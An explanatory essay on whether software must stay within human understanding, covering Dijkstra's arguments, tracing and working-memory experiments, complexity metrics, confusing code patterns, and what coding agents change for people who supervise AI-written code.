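# Human cognitive limits and the oversight of machine-written code

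## The claim that programs must fit human understanding

The source code of a large system can run to hundreds of thousands of lines or more, and no programmer can keep more than a small part of it in mind at once. Since the late 1960s, some computer scientists have concluded from this that programs must stay within what people can understand. That conclusion matters again now that AI systems write a good deal of code and people are accountable for it.

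### Basic terms

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free, and a programmer writes the condition as "more than 50". The mistake in the code is a fault, also called a bug or defect. A customer who spends exactly 50 euros then pays for shipping, and this observable wrong behaviour is a failure. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure, because only particular inputs trigger it. Programmers look for failures with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests with orders of 30 and 80 euros would pass here without revealing the fault.

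On most teams, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. Someone else then examines the proposal in a step called code review. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little human direction, so it can take the programmer's place as the author.

In psychology, working memory is the small store in which a person keeps and manipulates information during a task, such as the intermediate sums in mental arithmetic. A chunk is a group of details that a person has learned to treat as one item. For example, an experienced programmer reads three lines of code that exchange two values as a single swap, while a beginner reads three separate steps and has to keep track of a temporary value. Chunks let experienced programmers take in more code with the same small working memory.

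### Dijkstra's case for manageable programs

The best-known statement of the claim is in *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger W. Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture. Dijkstra discussed the software crisis, a run of late and unreliable projects that the profession had first openly admitted at a conference in 1968. He thought the crisis arose because machines had become more than a thousand times as powerful and society's ambitions had grown with them, but programmers had not kept up.

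Dijkstra's central observation was that programs for the same task can "differ tremendously in their intellectual manageability". Two programs may give identical answers to every input, yet one can be checked with a short chain of reasoning while the other is too hard for any reader to check. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the programmer's choices rather than the problem. His example was the goto statement, which sends the machine to another point in the program. In code full of such jumps, a reader can work out what is true at a given line only by considering every route the machine might have taken to reach it. A programming language can rule out goto statements, but other rules depend on the programmer's discipline. One is that nobody should write a loop, a set of instructions that the machine repeats, without proving that it ends and stating what stays true on each repetition.

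Dijkstra called brainpower "by far our scarcest resource" and wanted to judge programming languages by how much of it they use up. In his view, a competent programmer knows the limits of his own mind and avoids clever tricks. He described with some distaste a language whose users challenged each other to guess what one-line programs did.

Dijkstra therefore proposed that programmers confine themselves to programs they can manage intellectually. He assured his audience that this would restrict them little, since manageable programs exist for any problem a computer can solve. He gave six arguments that the restriction would help. Programmers would have fewer and simpler alternatives to choose between. They could develop a program together with a proof that it is correct, which he thought necessary because tests never show that faults are absent. Abstraction, describing a part by what it does,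 would keep the effort of understanding a program from growing faster than its length. Better languages would improve programmers' habits of thought. Finally, the problems that people can solve well would turn out to be those that divide cleanly into parts.

These are arguments from experience and reasoning. The lecture's only experimental evidence is an informal trial in which experienced volunteers all missed the simplest solution because they could not think of repetition without a counter. Dijkstra conceded that his last argument, about problems that divide cleanly, was hard to support by experiment.

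Dijkstra also predicted that, well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the kinds of systems that strained their ability when he wrote, with a few percent of the labour and almost no faults. A later commentary on the blog Wordyard judged the first half of the prediction essentially right, because the field went on to produce more ambitious systems, but saw no sign of the second. The verdict on the first half is generous, since building more ambitious systems doesn't show that labour fell so far. The commentary also points out a difficulty for Dijkstra's proposal, which is that software developers keep moving to the edge of what they can do because the worthwhile projects are there. Dijkstra had expected this, and warned that better tools would only free programmers to attempt problems beyond their present capacity.

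### Three versions of the claim

"Programs must fit human understanding" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The strict version of the claim is that people cannot build or maintain software beyond their understanding. Dijkstra came close to this in another lecture of those years, *On the reliability of programs*, where he said that once a programmer loses his intellectual grip on a program, he will never make it reliable.

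On the graded version people can do it, but faults multiply and costs rise as understanding falls behind. A calculation that Dijkstra gave in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) shows why the slope might be steep. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the chance P that the whole program is correct is roughly

P = p^N

If a program has a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct. If each component is only 99% likely to be correct, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that faults occur independently, but it explains how a small loss of care per component, hardly noticeable in a short program, can make a long one very unlikely to be correct.

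The normative version is that people should not build software they cannot understand, whether or not they are able to build it. Dijkstra's proposal in the 1972 lecture takes this form. The normative version does not require the strict version to be true, and in one respect it fits better with the graded version, because a rule against building such programs has a point only if people can build them and are tempted to. How binding the rule is then depends on how much harm a failure would do and what people would lose without the program.

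### The argument behind the claim

The reasoning that supports all three versions has four premises:

1. Software that stays in use needs correction and change.
2. To correct a program, someone must diagnose the cause of a failure and predict what a proposed change will do.
3. Diagnosis and prediction need a mind that can hold the relevant parts of the program together.
4. That capacity is small.

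If all four hold, nobody can reliably correct a program once the parts that bear on a correction exceed what a mind can hold.

The need for change is the least controversial of these. Peter Naur pointed out in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program serves some activity in the world and has to change when that activity changes. He also described two cases that bear on diagnosis and prediction. One concerned a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, and they relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Other groups, who ran particular installations and had the full documentation, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

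In the other case, a team wanted to extend a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The team had the complete code, written discussions of the design and access to the original developers, but several of its major proposals would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing design. Naur concluded that the essential product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that documents cannot fully replace it.

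Both cases are reports from practice with no comparison group. They are consistent with the premise that correction depends on what somebody knows, but less so with the idea that it depends entirely on the size of working memory, because the people who found the faults had built up their knowledge in long-term memory over years and had the code in front of them. A person needs to hold in mind only what is relevant to the current question, which may be very little in a well-divided program, however long it is. *Code That Fits in Your Head*, a book of programming advice, starts from this point. *AI-friendly code?* (ploeh blog, 2026), by the same author, restates the book's premise that programming is hard for people because short-term memory is "shockingly limited". His remedy is to build every part of a program from a few smaller parts, and each of those from a few parts again. The argument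 therefore depends on how much of a program is relevant to a given question, and on how often a fault or a change involves more of it than a reader expected.

### Old systems that nobody fully understands

The obvious counterexample is the legacy system, old software that an organisation still depends on after the people who built it have gone. Because of staff turnover, the company that developed such a system may have nobody left who understands it well enough to maintain it, according to the Open University's *Approaches to software development*. Some of these programs nonetheless run well for decades. Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* describes code in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, that has worked with relatively few changes for so long that organisations struggle to justify replacing it. It also quotes a former chief information officer of the US Social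 Security Administration, who wanted his agency to work out the business rules embedded in its old systems and then rewrite them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) found that the 11 worst of 69 systems were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. Two Treasury systems, aged 51 and 59, ran on languages that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support.

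Taken at face value, this refutes the strict version, because governments run essential services on software that few people or none understand as a whole. Naur's own account offers a defence. He held that a program dies when the team that possesses its theory breaks up, but that a dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. This defence works for programs that don't change, but less well for tax software, for example, which must follow each change in the law and which programmers have presumably altered many times since its original developers retired.

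A better defence of the strict version is to require less understanding. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, observes that software development never required any one person to understand an entire system. A team's members need enough understanding between them to change the system safely. If the strict version requires only this, a half-understood legacy system no longer refutes it. But the claim then becomes hard to test, because whenever a change succeeds, defenders of the claim can reply that somebody must have understood enough.

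Legacy systems don't contradict the graded version of the claim. GAO found that agencies struggle to hire people who know the old languages and may have to pay a premium for them, and that old systems cost more to run as time passes. Those costs have other causes too, such as unsupported hardware, so the audit doesn't show how much of the expense is due to lost understanding. The existence of legacy systems cannot refute the normative version either, but its defenders have to explain why decades of useful service were not worth the risk.

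It also matters whose understanding a program fits, because people can use one competently without being able to repair it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis at MIT, gives the example of an airline reservation system that may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it.

### What a coding agent changes

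In Dijkstra's time and for decades afterwards, people wrote every program, and writing it forced them to understand at least some of it. Storey writes that even the author of messy code has a partial mental model, because they had to struggle with the problem. Someone who accepts code from an AI system can skip that struggle. The supervisor of a coding agent may know only what they asked for and that the tests pass.

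In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much writing a program helps a person understand it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and for a third task only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

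| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the AI assistant | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The graded version predicts this order, but the experiment probably overstates how well authors find faults in their own code. The faults were added after participants had finished writing, so anyone who remembered the original could notice a change, and participants credited memory for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code. Remembering the original would not help an author find a mistake that was already in it. Each task was also only a single method (a named block of code), and the assistant was a modest model in a chat window whose answers participants had to fit into the program themselves. Someone who hands a whole feature to a coding agent does much less of that work,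 and may be more like a person reading unfamiliar code.

Even before AI, programmers relied on code they had not understood, copying snippets from websites and building on other people's libraries. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, but conclude from 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts by practitioners that AI changes the scale and speed of the practice. They warn that a team may understand its code too poorly for the work it has to do, and that this problem can grow unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. Their sources are evidence of what worries practitioners, but not of how common the problem is.

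Coding agents also challenge the premise that diagnosis and prediction need a mind able to hold the relevant parts of a program, because the argument doesn't require that mind to be human. Some teams already use AI to diagnose and fix bugs. A practitioner in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described asking the AI to analyse and fix a bug, then running tests to check that everything else still worked. If that procedure is reliable, a program can still be corrected after it outgrows its human supervisors' understanding. It is less clear whether the procedure is reliable for large programs. The ploeh blog relays developers' complaints that language models also have more trouble extending a system without breaking something as it grows. Some of those developers suspect that the cause is the context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once.

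## Predicting what code will do by tracing it

People who argue that programs must fit human understanding assume that a small working memory limits how well people can predict what code will do. The simplest task researchers can use to test this assumption is tracing, which means working out by hand, step by step, what a program does on a given input.

### A trace of eight lines

The program below is written in the programming language Python. Lines 1 and 2 define a function, a named piece of code that other lines can use. This one subtracts its second input, b, from its first input, a. The trace begins at line 3.

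```
1  def minus(a, b):
2      return a - b
3  x = 8
4  y = x - 3
5  z = y + 4
6  if z > x:
7      x = minus(z, minus(x, y))
8  print(x + y)
```

| After | x | y | z | What else the reader has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | 8 | | | |
| Line 4 | 8 | 5 | | |
| Line 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 | |
| Line 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 is more than 8, so line 7 runs |
| Line 7, inner call | 8 | 5 | 9 | The inner call gives 8 − 5 = 3; the outer call still has to use a = 9 |
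| Line 7, outer call | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 − 3 = 6 replaces the old value of x |
| Line 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | The program prints 11 |

The inner call on line 7 is the hardest part to trace. The reader has to remember six values: x, y and z, the inner call's a and b, and the 9 that the outer call will use. The name a also has two meanings, 8 in the inner call and 9 in the outer one. A reader who returns to the outer call still thinking a is 8 works out 8 − 3 = 5, and ends with 10 instead of 11.

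Swapping two values can do more damage. If the reader reaches line 6 remembering that y is 9 and z is 5, the condition looks false, so they skip line 7 and predict 17. Neither wrong answer looks odd, and the reader would probably notice the mistake only by tracing the program again.

A reader who traces the program perfectly still learns only what happens when x starts at 8. Algebra covers any starting value n: y is n − 3 and z is n + 1, so the condition on line 6 always holds, the inner call always gives 3, and the program prints 2n − 5. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, distinguish tracing from this general understanding, program comprehension. They think comprehension probably depends partly on tracing skill, because students who trace well also tend to do better on comprehension questions.

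### How many values a person can hold

The best-known figure for the capacity of short-term memory comes from the psychologist George Miller, who in 1956 summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks in simple memory tasks. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, used a wide range of later data to argue for a limit of three to five chunks. The inner call in the example has six values, which is within Miller's limit but above Cowan's.

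The two figures differ mainly because it is hard to tell how many chunks someone is using. A person remembering the digits 1, 9, 8, 4, 7, 3 and 6 can store the first four as a year and silently repeat the list until they answer. They recall seven digits but may have used only four chunks. Cowan's lower figure comes from conditions that make such grouping and repetition difficult. According to Cowan, Miller's seven was a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

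### What happens when people trace

Crichton and colleagues ran four experiments to find out how these limits apply to programs. They recruited 15 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to pass a short test of Python tracing and were told not to write anything down.

The first experiment measured memory alone. Participants saw ten pairs such as x = 4, each for two seconds, and then gave the value of every variable in a random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, but the difference was not statistically significant. The often-repeated figure of about seven variable/value pairs comes from this test. The researchers had expected about five, as in earlier experiments with pairs of words, and attributed the higher result to the lack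 of a distracting task before recall. Scores varied greatly, with five of the 15 participants averaging nine or more in both conditions. Because everyone took part remotely, the researchers had to trust that nobody was taking notes.

In the second experiment, participants had to calculate as well. They saw an 11-line program one line at a time, each line adding or subtracting earlier values, and could not look back. The trial ended at the first mistake. After excluding one person, the researchers estimated a capacity of 5.9 variables, based on participants reaching line 7.9 on average. That is lower than in the first experiment, but again the difference was not significant.

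Of 101 errors, 53 matched the answer a participant would have reached by using one variable's value in place of another's. The other 48 looked like faulty arithmetic. Half of the arithmetic errors had happened by about line 3.5, but the swaps typically came around line 7, when participants had more pairs of variables and values to keep apart. The evidence for swapping is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest. A wrong answer can match some swap by chance in many more ways with seven numbers in play than with three, so the method would label more of the late errors as swaps even if participants were guessing.

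Real programmers can usually see the whole program, and the last two experiments allowed for this. In the third, the screen blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person looked at. Participants traced either linearly, from the first line to the last, or on demand. In the example above, tracing on demand would mean starting at line 8, seeing that the answer needs x and y, and going back to find them. Overall, 55% of traces were on demand, and nine of the 12 people whose data the researchers kept used the same strategy in at least 70% of their trials.

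The on-demand readers made 1.37 more return visits per line. Crichton and colleagues count these visits as lapses of memory and conclude that remembering one's route through a program is harder than remembering values. But a return visit may also be deliberate, because a reader who knows that a line will stay on the screen has little reason to memorise it.

The fourth experiment split the arithmetic into functions and showed one function at a time. In 54% of the trials, participants began with a function other than the one that gave the answer, and many appeared to click through all the functions and assemble the answer at the end. The researchers had expected most people to start from the function that gave the answer and follow its calls. The two strategies no longer differed significantly in the number of repeat visits.

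The programs in these experiments used only small whole numbers, addition and subtraction. They had no conditions or loops, and no variable changed value after it was first set. The example above goes beyond what the experiments tested, because line 7 replaces the value of x.

### More paths than anyone can trace

A better memory would not make tracing a way to check a whole program, because the number of routes through the code grows too fast. Suppose a program contains 20 conditions one after another, each of which sends the machine one of two ways, and that every combination can occur. The number of different paths is

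2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^20 = 1,048,576

At one minute per path, a reader would need about two years without sleep to trace every one. One more condition would double the work. Loops add further paths, since each possible number of repetitions is a separate path. Each trace also covers only one of the inputs that lead down its path.

People get around this by reasoning about parts. If the 20 conditions don't affect one another's results, a reader can check the two outcomes of each separately, for a total of only 40 cases. Dijkstra hoped to get this saving from abstraction. The saving disappears when the parts interact, and a reader has to read the code to be sure that they don't. For example, the third condition might change a value that the seventeenth depends on.

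### The limit on every general procedure

One limit on predicting what code will do does not depend on human memory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to a copy of itself, then runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

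Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result about stopping to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the answer zero for some input. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, even if the reader following the procedure has perfect memory and unlimited patience.

Both results are about procedures that must work for all programs, so they don't settle what anyone can find out about a particular one. The eight-line example obviously stops, because it has no loop, and so does a loop that counts down from ten to zero. The results also allow for a method that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". Programmers can also choose to write programs whose behaviour is easy to establish, as Dijkstra wanted when he asked for a proof that each loop ends.

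A program can also be easy to hold in mind but hard to predict. A few lines of code can search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop on finding it. A reader can easily trace the program's first hundred steps, but to know whether it ever stops, they would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical claim from 1742, is true. Most of the difficulty programmers have with ordinary code comes instead from the number of details they would have to track to work out the answer.

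### Measuring how hard code is to predict

If some code is harder to predict than other code, a team would like to know which before anyone makes a mistake with it. The most widely used measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. To compute it, one draws the program as a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a block of code that always runs from start to end, and each arrow is a possible move from one block to the next. The formula is

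M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of arrows, N the number of points and P the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single function or main program.

In the example, lines 3 to 6 form one block, line 7 a second and line 8 a third. Arrows run from the first block to each of the others, and from line 7 to line 8, so the complexity of the main program is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. If all the decisions in a program are two-way, its complexity is also the number of decisions plus one. The program with 20 conditions has a complexity of 21, although it has more than a million paths.

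The score of 2 doesn't reflect anything that made the example difficult. It would be the same without the nested call or the change to x. It also counts a path that can never run, because the condition on line 6 is always true.

Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, tested how well such measures match the effort that code demands. Nineteen students with a medium level of programming experience read 16 short pieces of Java code and had up to 60 seconds to work out what each would print. As they worked, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked changes in blood oxygen, a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. In some tasks the students only looked for brackets in the code, so that the researchers could separate the effort of understanding code from the effort of looking at it.

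Participants took 32 seconds on average and got 72% of the answers right. The researchers compared 41 complexity measures with these results and the scans. Four of the measures were the main representatives of their type. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | What it reflects | Correct answers | Time taken | Activity in an area associated with attention and working memory |
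|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Length | −0.46 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Halstead | Vocabulary: the symbols and names in the code | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| DepDegree | How much values depend on earlier values | −0.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Decisions | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Cyclomatic complexity predicted almost nothing. Three of the code samples scored 7, yet everyone solved one of them and only 32% solved another. Peitek and colleagues point out that programmers following a particular input don't consider every path, and can skip the remaining conditions once they have found the answer. The measure also counts a loop as one more decision, although a person tracing it may have to repeat it several times.

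The other three measures did better but still left most of the variation unexplained, and none of the 37 further measures reliably predicted overall effort. Peitek and colleagues conclude from the scans that the length of code drives how much attention programmers give it, and that a large vocabulary burdens working memory in particular. The second conclusion fits the tracing experiments, where people lost track of which value belonged to which name, but it is less secure than the behavioural results because the brain areas active during working memory use are also active during other kinds of mental work.

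Participants' own difficulty ratings tracked correct answers more closely than any formula did, with a correlation of −0.77. But they sorted the samples by difficulty only after they had worked on the code, so the ratings don't help a team that wants a warning in advance.

Cyclomatic complexity may still pick out very tangled code, even if it can't rank short and fairly simple pieces. The samples had to fit on the scanner's screen and only ranged from 3 to 8 on that measure. SonarQube, a popular tool that checks code automatically, warns only above 10.

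### Tiny patterns that mislead

A second source of wrong predictions is small, confusing patterns that can mislead people even in short pieces of code. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest such patterns, which they call atoms of confusion. They took 19 candidates from winning entries in a contest for the most baffling C programs. For each candidate, they wrote short pieces of code that contained the pattern and equivalent pieces that didn't. Then they asked 73 people what the code would print.

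Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more errors. One of them involves a shorthand that C programmers can define for a piece of text:

```
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;
```

V1 is 62, not the 126 that most people would expect from 63 × 2, because C pastes the text in as it stands and the second line becomes 64 − 1 × 2. The largest effect came from a leading zero, which marks a number in C as base eight, so 013 equals 11. According to the slides from Gopstein and colleagues' talk on the work, using 013 instead of 11 lowered the rate of correct answers by 60 percentage points. The smallest confirmed effect was 10 points.

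Gopstein and colleagues then took four of the contest programs, gave them ordinary layout and neutral names, and produced a version of each without the confusing patterns. Another 43 people traced the programs. Those who had the cleaned-up versions were five times as likely to get the whole output right, and gave up a quarter as often. The starting programs were unusually bad, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same changes would improve average code.

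The effect also appears in Java. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the test with 132 students and found that mistakes were between 2.7 and 56 times as likely for seven of the 14 patterns. According to the talk slides, one of the patterns occurs tens of thousands of times in Linux, a widely used operating system. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, found that bug fixes remove such patterns more often than other changes do. The patterns may cause the bugs, or hurried or intricate code may tend to contain both.

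A later study shows that the errors have several causes. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, asked 14 programmers to talk through eight pieces of code each. The programmers gave 17 wrong answers. Four students gave 14 of these, and nine professionals gave the other three. Most of the mistakes came from not knowing a rule of the language or remembering it wrongly, which more working memory would not prevent.

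At least one mistake looked like the swaps in the tracing experiments. A developer with 39 years of programming experience correctly said that one variable was 2 and the other was 1, then said the program would print them the other way round. Some participants were also right by luck. One believed that C evaluates "and" and "or" strictly from left to right, which is false but happened to give the correct answer for that expression. A test that records only the predicted output would miss this misunderstanding, so the original experiment may have undercounted misunderstandings.

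### How far the results reach real systems

All of these studies used code that fits on a screen, and most took away the help that programmers normally have. Real code usually has meaningful names, and a programmer in doubt can run the program. In *Toward a Theory of Programming Language and Reasoning Assistant Design*, Coblenz (2021) lists three ways to work around a small short-term memory: relying on long-term memory, combining details into chunks, and writing things down. The tracing experiments tried to exclude all three, so they show how people perform with working memory alone. The "seven variables" figure therefore doesn't measure the size of program that a professional can handle.

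There is some direct evidence that memory capacity matters less in ordinary programming tasks. In *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?* (2023), Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues gave 32 people, mostly students, standard tests of memory and attention, then had each fix two bugs and write two small features. The correctness of their work was significantly related to years of programming experience but not to working memory scores.

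This is evidence against the idea that a good memory makes a good programmer. It is weaker evidence against a limit that applies to everyone. If all 32 people have a small working memory, the differences between them may matter much less than what they have learned. A group of 32 is also too small to rule out a modest effect.

Real systems are harder to trace than the snippets in other ways. Crichton and colleagues analysed every function in Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language, and found up to 18 variables in use at once in some functions. Variables in such code often hold lists or records instead of single digits, and their values change as the program runs. Peitek and colleagues warn that their results don't easily extend to expert programmers or large codebases.

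The number of paths through a program doesn't depend on any experiment, and it rises as programs grow, which makes tracing harder. The finding that small patterns mislead people probably carries over to working software, since the same patterns occur there, although they seem to mislead professionals much less often than students. The exact capacities and correlations are unlikely to carry over.

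A real task resembles the experiments less when the person can do more than read the code. A programmer with the code open in an editor, for example, can run it and inspect the values. Crichton and colleagues note that GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests had no place for rough notes about values or paths through the code. A reviewer who judges a change on that page without running it traces it from memory, much as the participants did, but the code is longer and someone else designed it.

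## Understanding systems too large to trace

Programmers repair and extend systems of several hundred thousand lines, sometimes millions, although they could trace only a tiny part of that code by hand. They work out what most of the code is for without following every line, and this takes up much of their day. In *Measuring program comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded how 78 professional developers on seven projects used their computers over 3,148 working hours. On average, the developers spent about 58% of their time on comprehension, which included reading online tutorials and inspecting running programs. Senior developers spent a significantly smaller share than junior ones.

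The researchers inferred comprehension from activity on the screen, so the figure shows how long people spent trying to understand code, not how well they understood it. Siegmund writes in *Program Comprehension*, a review of the field, that the share of time spent on comprehension has not fallen notably in more than 30 years, despite better languages and tools, though software has also become more complex.

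People save effort by choosing what to read. *Understanding Large-Scale Software* (Levy, 2018), a master's thesis based on interviews with 11 experienced software professionals, cites a case study of a system of 500,000 lines. The person studying the system eventually located about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding it. Those lines were only 5% of the code, but still far more than anyone could trace.

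### Reading from the details up or from the purpose down

The short Python program below works through a list of marks. It repeats the two indented lines for each mark.

```
total = 0
count = 0
for mark in marks:
    total = total + mark
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

In bottom-up comprehension, the reader starts with the statements and groups them into chunks. In a program that prints an average mark, for example, some lines add up the marks and others count them. The reader can then forget the lines and remember "average mark", which may become part of a larger chunk such as "school report". Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) proposed a model in which chunking begins with single statements, while Pennington thought it begins with structures such as loops. Siegmund describes an experiment in which Pennington had people study some code and then judge whether particular statements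 had been in it. They answered faster if they had just seen a related statement, which suggests that they had stored the two close together in memory.

In top-down comprehension, the reader starts with a guess about what the code is for and looks for familiar cues, which researchers call beacons. Someone who expects the code to compute an average looks for a running total and a counter, finds both at a glance and moves on. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, argued that experts know many such stock fragments and the conventions for combining them. They had programmers fill in a missing line or recall short pieces of code word for word. According to Siegmund, experienced programmers were as slow as beginners when the code broke the usual conventions. An expert's speed therefore depends partly on whether the code follows those conventions.

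Reading top-down is faster, so programmers go through the statements only where they must. But a reader who finds the expected cues may stop too early. If the second line of the example set the counter to 1, the code would still look like it computes an average, but the result would be wrong.

Most of these experiments used short programs. In one exception from Siegmund's review, developers talked through a maintenance task on a system of more than 40,000 lines. They built several models of the code and kept switching between them. Many of the professionals Levy interviewed recommended that newcomers do something similar by starting with an overview, making a small repair in one part of the system, and then returning to the overview with a better idea of where that part belongs.

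### What experts remember of a program

If experts take in more code because they recognise familiar groups of lines, shuffling the lines should remove much of their advantage. Psychologists had already found this pattern with chess players, who remembered positions from real games far better than random ones. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, tested this with a 31-line program. They showed half of their 53 participants the normal program and the other half a scrambled version. In each of five trials, participants studied the program for two minutes and then had three minutes to write down what they remembered.

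With the normal program, experts recalled the most lines and beginners the fewest, and the gap widened from one round to the next. By the last round, all the experts, 83% of the intermediates and none of the beginners remembered the first line of a loop that read in a table of numbers. With the scrambled program, experts did not do significantly better than beginners. But the experiment had only six experts, three for each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

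Other experiments suggest that it did. Gobet and Oliver (2016), in *Memory for the Random*, reviewed four studies in which experts recalled more than novices even when the code was scrambled. They attribute this to experts knowing thousands of fragments, a few of which they will recognise by luck in any arrangement. Scrambling therefore reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. In one of the four studies, experts recalled as much as they did from the normal program when its sections were shuffled but the lines within each section stayed in order, as one would expect if they remembered sections as units. In another, which used a longer program in a different language, shuffling the sections did lower recall.

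The size of the effect in modern code is uncertain. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What's in a chunk?*, De Groot repeated the recall test online with a piece of Java and found only marginally significant effects of expertise or scrambling.

In one experiment in Gobet and Oliver's review, researchers also estimated the size of chunks by treating items recalled without a ten-second pause as one group. Experts' chunks averaged 3.5 items and novices' 2.4. Four such chunks would hold 14 items for an expert and about 10 for a novice, far too few to explain how anyone works on half a million lines. Chunks can contain other chunks, so the real advantage may be much greater, but only if the program divides into parts that a reader can safely treat as units.

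### How abstraction could keep the effort down

Dijkstra wanted programmers to build those units into the program. In 1972 some people believed that the effort to design a program grows with the square of its length, so a program ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. Dijkstra replied that nobody had proved this law. He assumed that, with suitable abstraction, the effort to write or understand a program need only grow in proportion to its length.

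Counting pairs of parts shows how both could be true of different programs. If any part may affect any other, a reader has to consider every pair, and n parts form

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, or 499,500 for a program of 1,000 parts. Now suppose the programmer arranges the parts in groups of ten, gives each group a short description of what it does, and then groups the descriptions in tens until one remains. There are 100 groups at the bottom, 10 above them and one at the top. Each of the 111 groups contains 45 pairs, which makes 4,995 in all. In general the count is 5(n − 1), so doubling the length roughly doubles the work.

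Answering a single question takes even less reading. To see how one part fits into the whole, a reader needs only the descriptions in that part's group and the groups above it. That is 30 descriptions for a program of 1,000 parts and 60 for a program of a million.

Abstraction, which lets people rely on descriptions of groups of parts instead of reading all the code, is the strongest reply to the strict claim that people cannot build or maintain software beyond their understanding. On this view, understanding is still necessary, but a longer program need not demand much more of it at any one time. This holds only if parts in different groups affect each other solely in ways that the descriptions cover. Dijkstra saw abstraction as a way to be "absolutely precise" at a new level. The precision matters because readers would have to go back to the code if a description were vague.

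Dijkstra made this assumption because he had looked hard for a fundamental cause that would stop abstraction from working well enough and had found none. He added that experience had not yet disproved it. Later measurements don't settle the matter. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* found that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of how hard code is to understand. That result covers only single methods, so it is compatible with either law for whole systems.

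### Hiding decisions inside modules

Programmers still have to decide where to divide a program. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program that makes an index. The program takes each line of a text, moves words from the front to the back one at a time, and lists all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. For example, "Cats chase mice" also gives "chase mice Cats" and "mice Cats chase".

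The usual approach gave each step of the work its own module: reading the lines, shifting the words, putting the versions in order and printing them. Parnas proposed instead that each module should hide one design decision from the rest of the program, an approach called information hiding. For example, one module stores the lines and the others access them by calling its functions, so programmers working on the other modules don't need to know how the lines are stored. Parnas then considered five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

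| Decision to change | Modules affected when divided by step | Modules affected when divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | All | One |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | One |
| Keeping an index of the shifted versions instead of full copies | Shifting, ordering and printing | Shifting |
| Putting the whole list in order at once | Ordering and printing | Ordering |

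Parnas pointed out that both designs could produce identical machine instructions. They differ only in the forms that people read and change, so the second design makes the program easier to manage without altering what it does.

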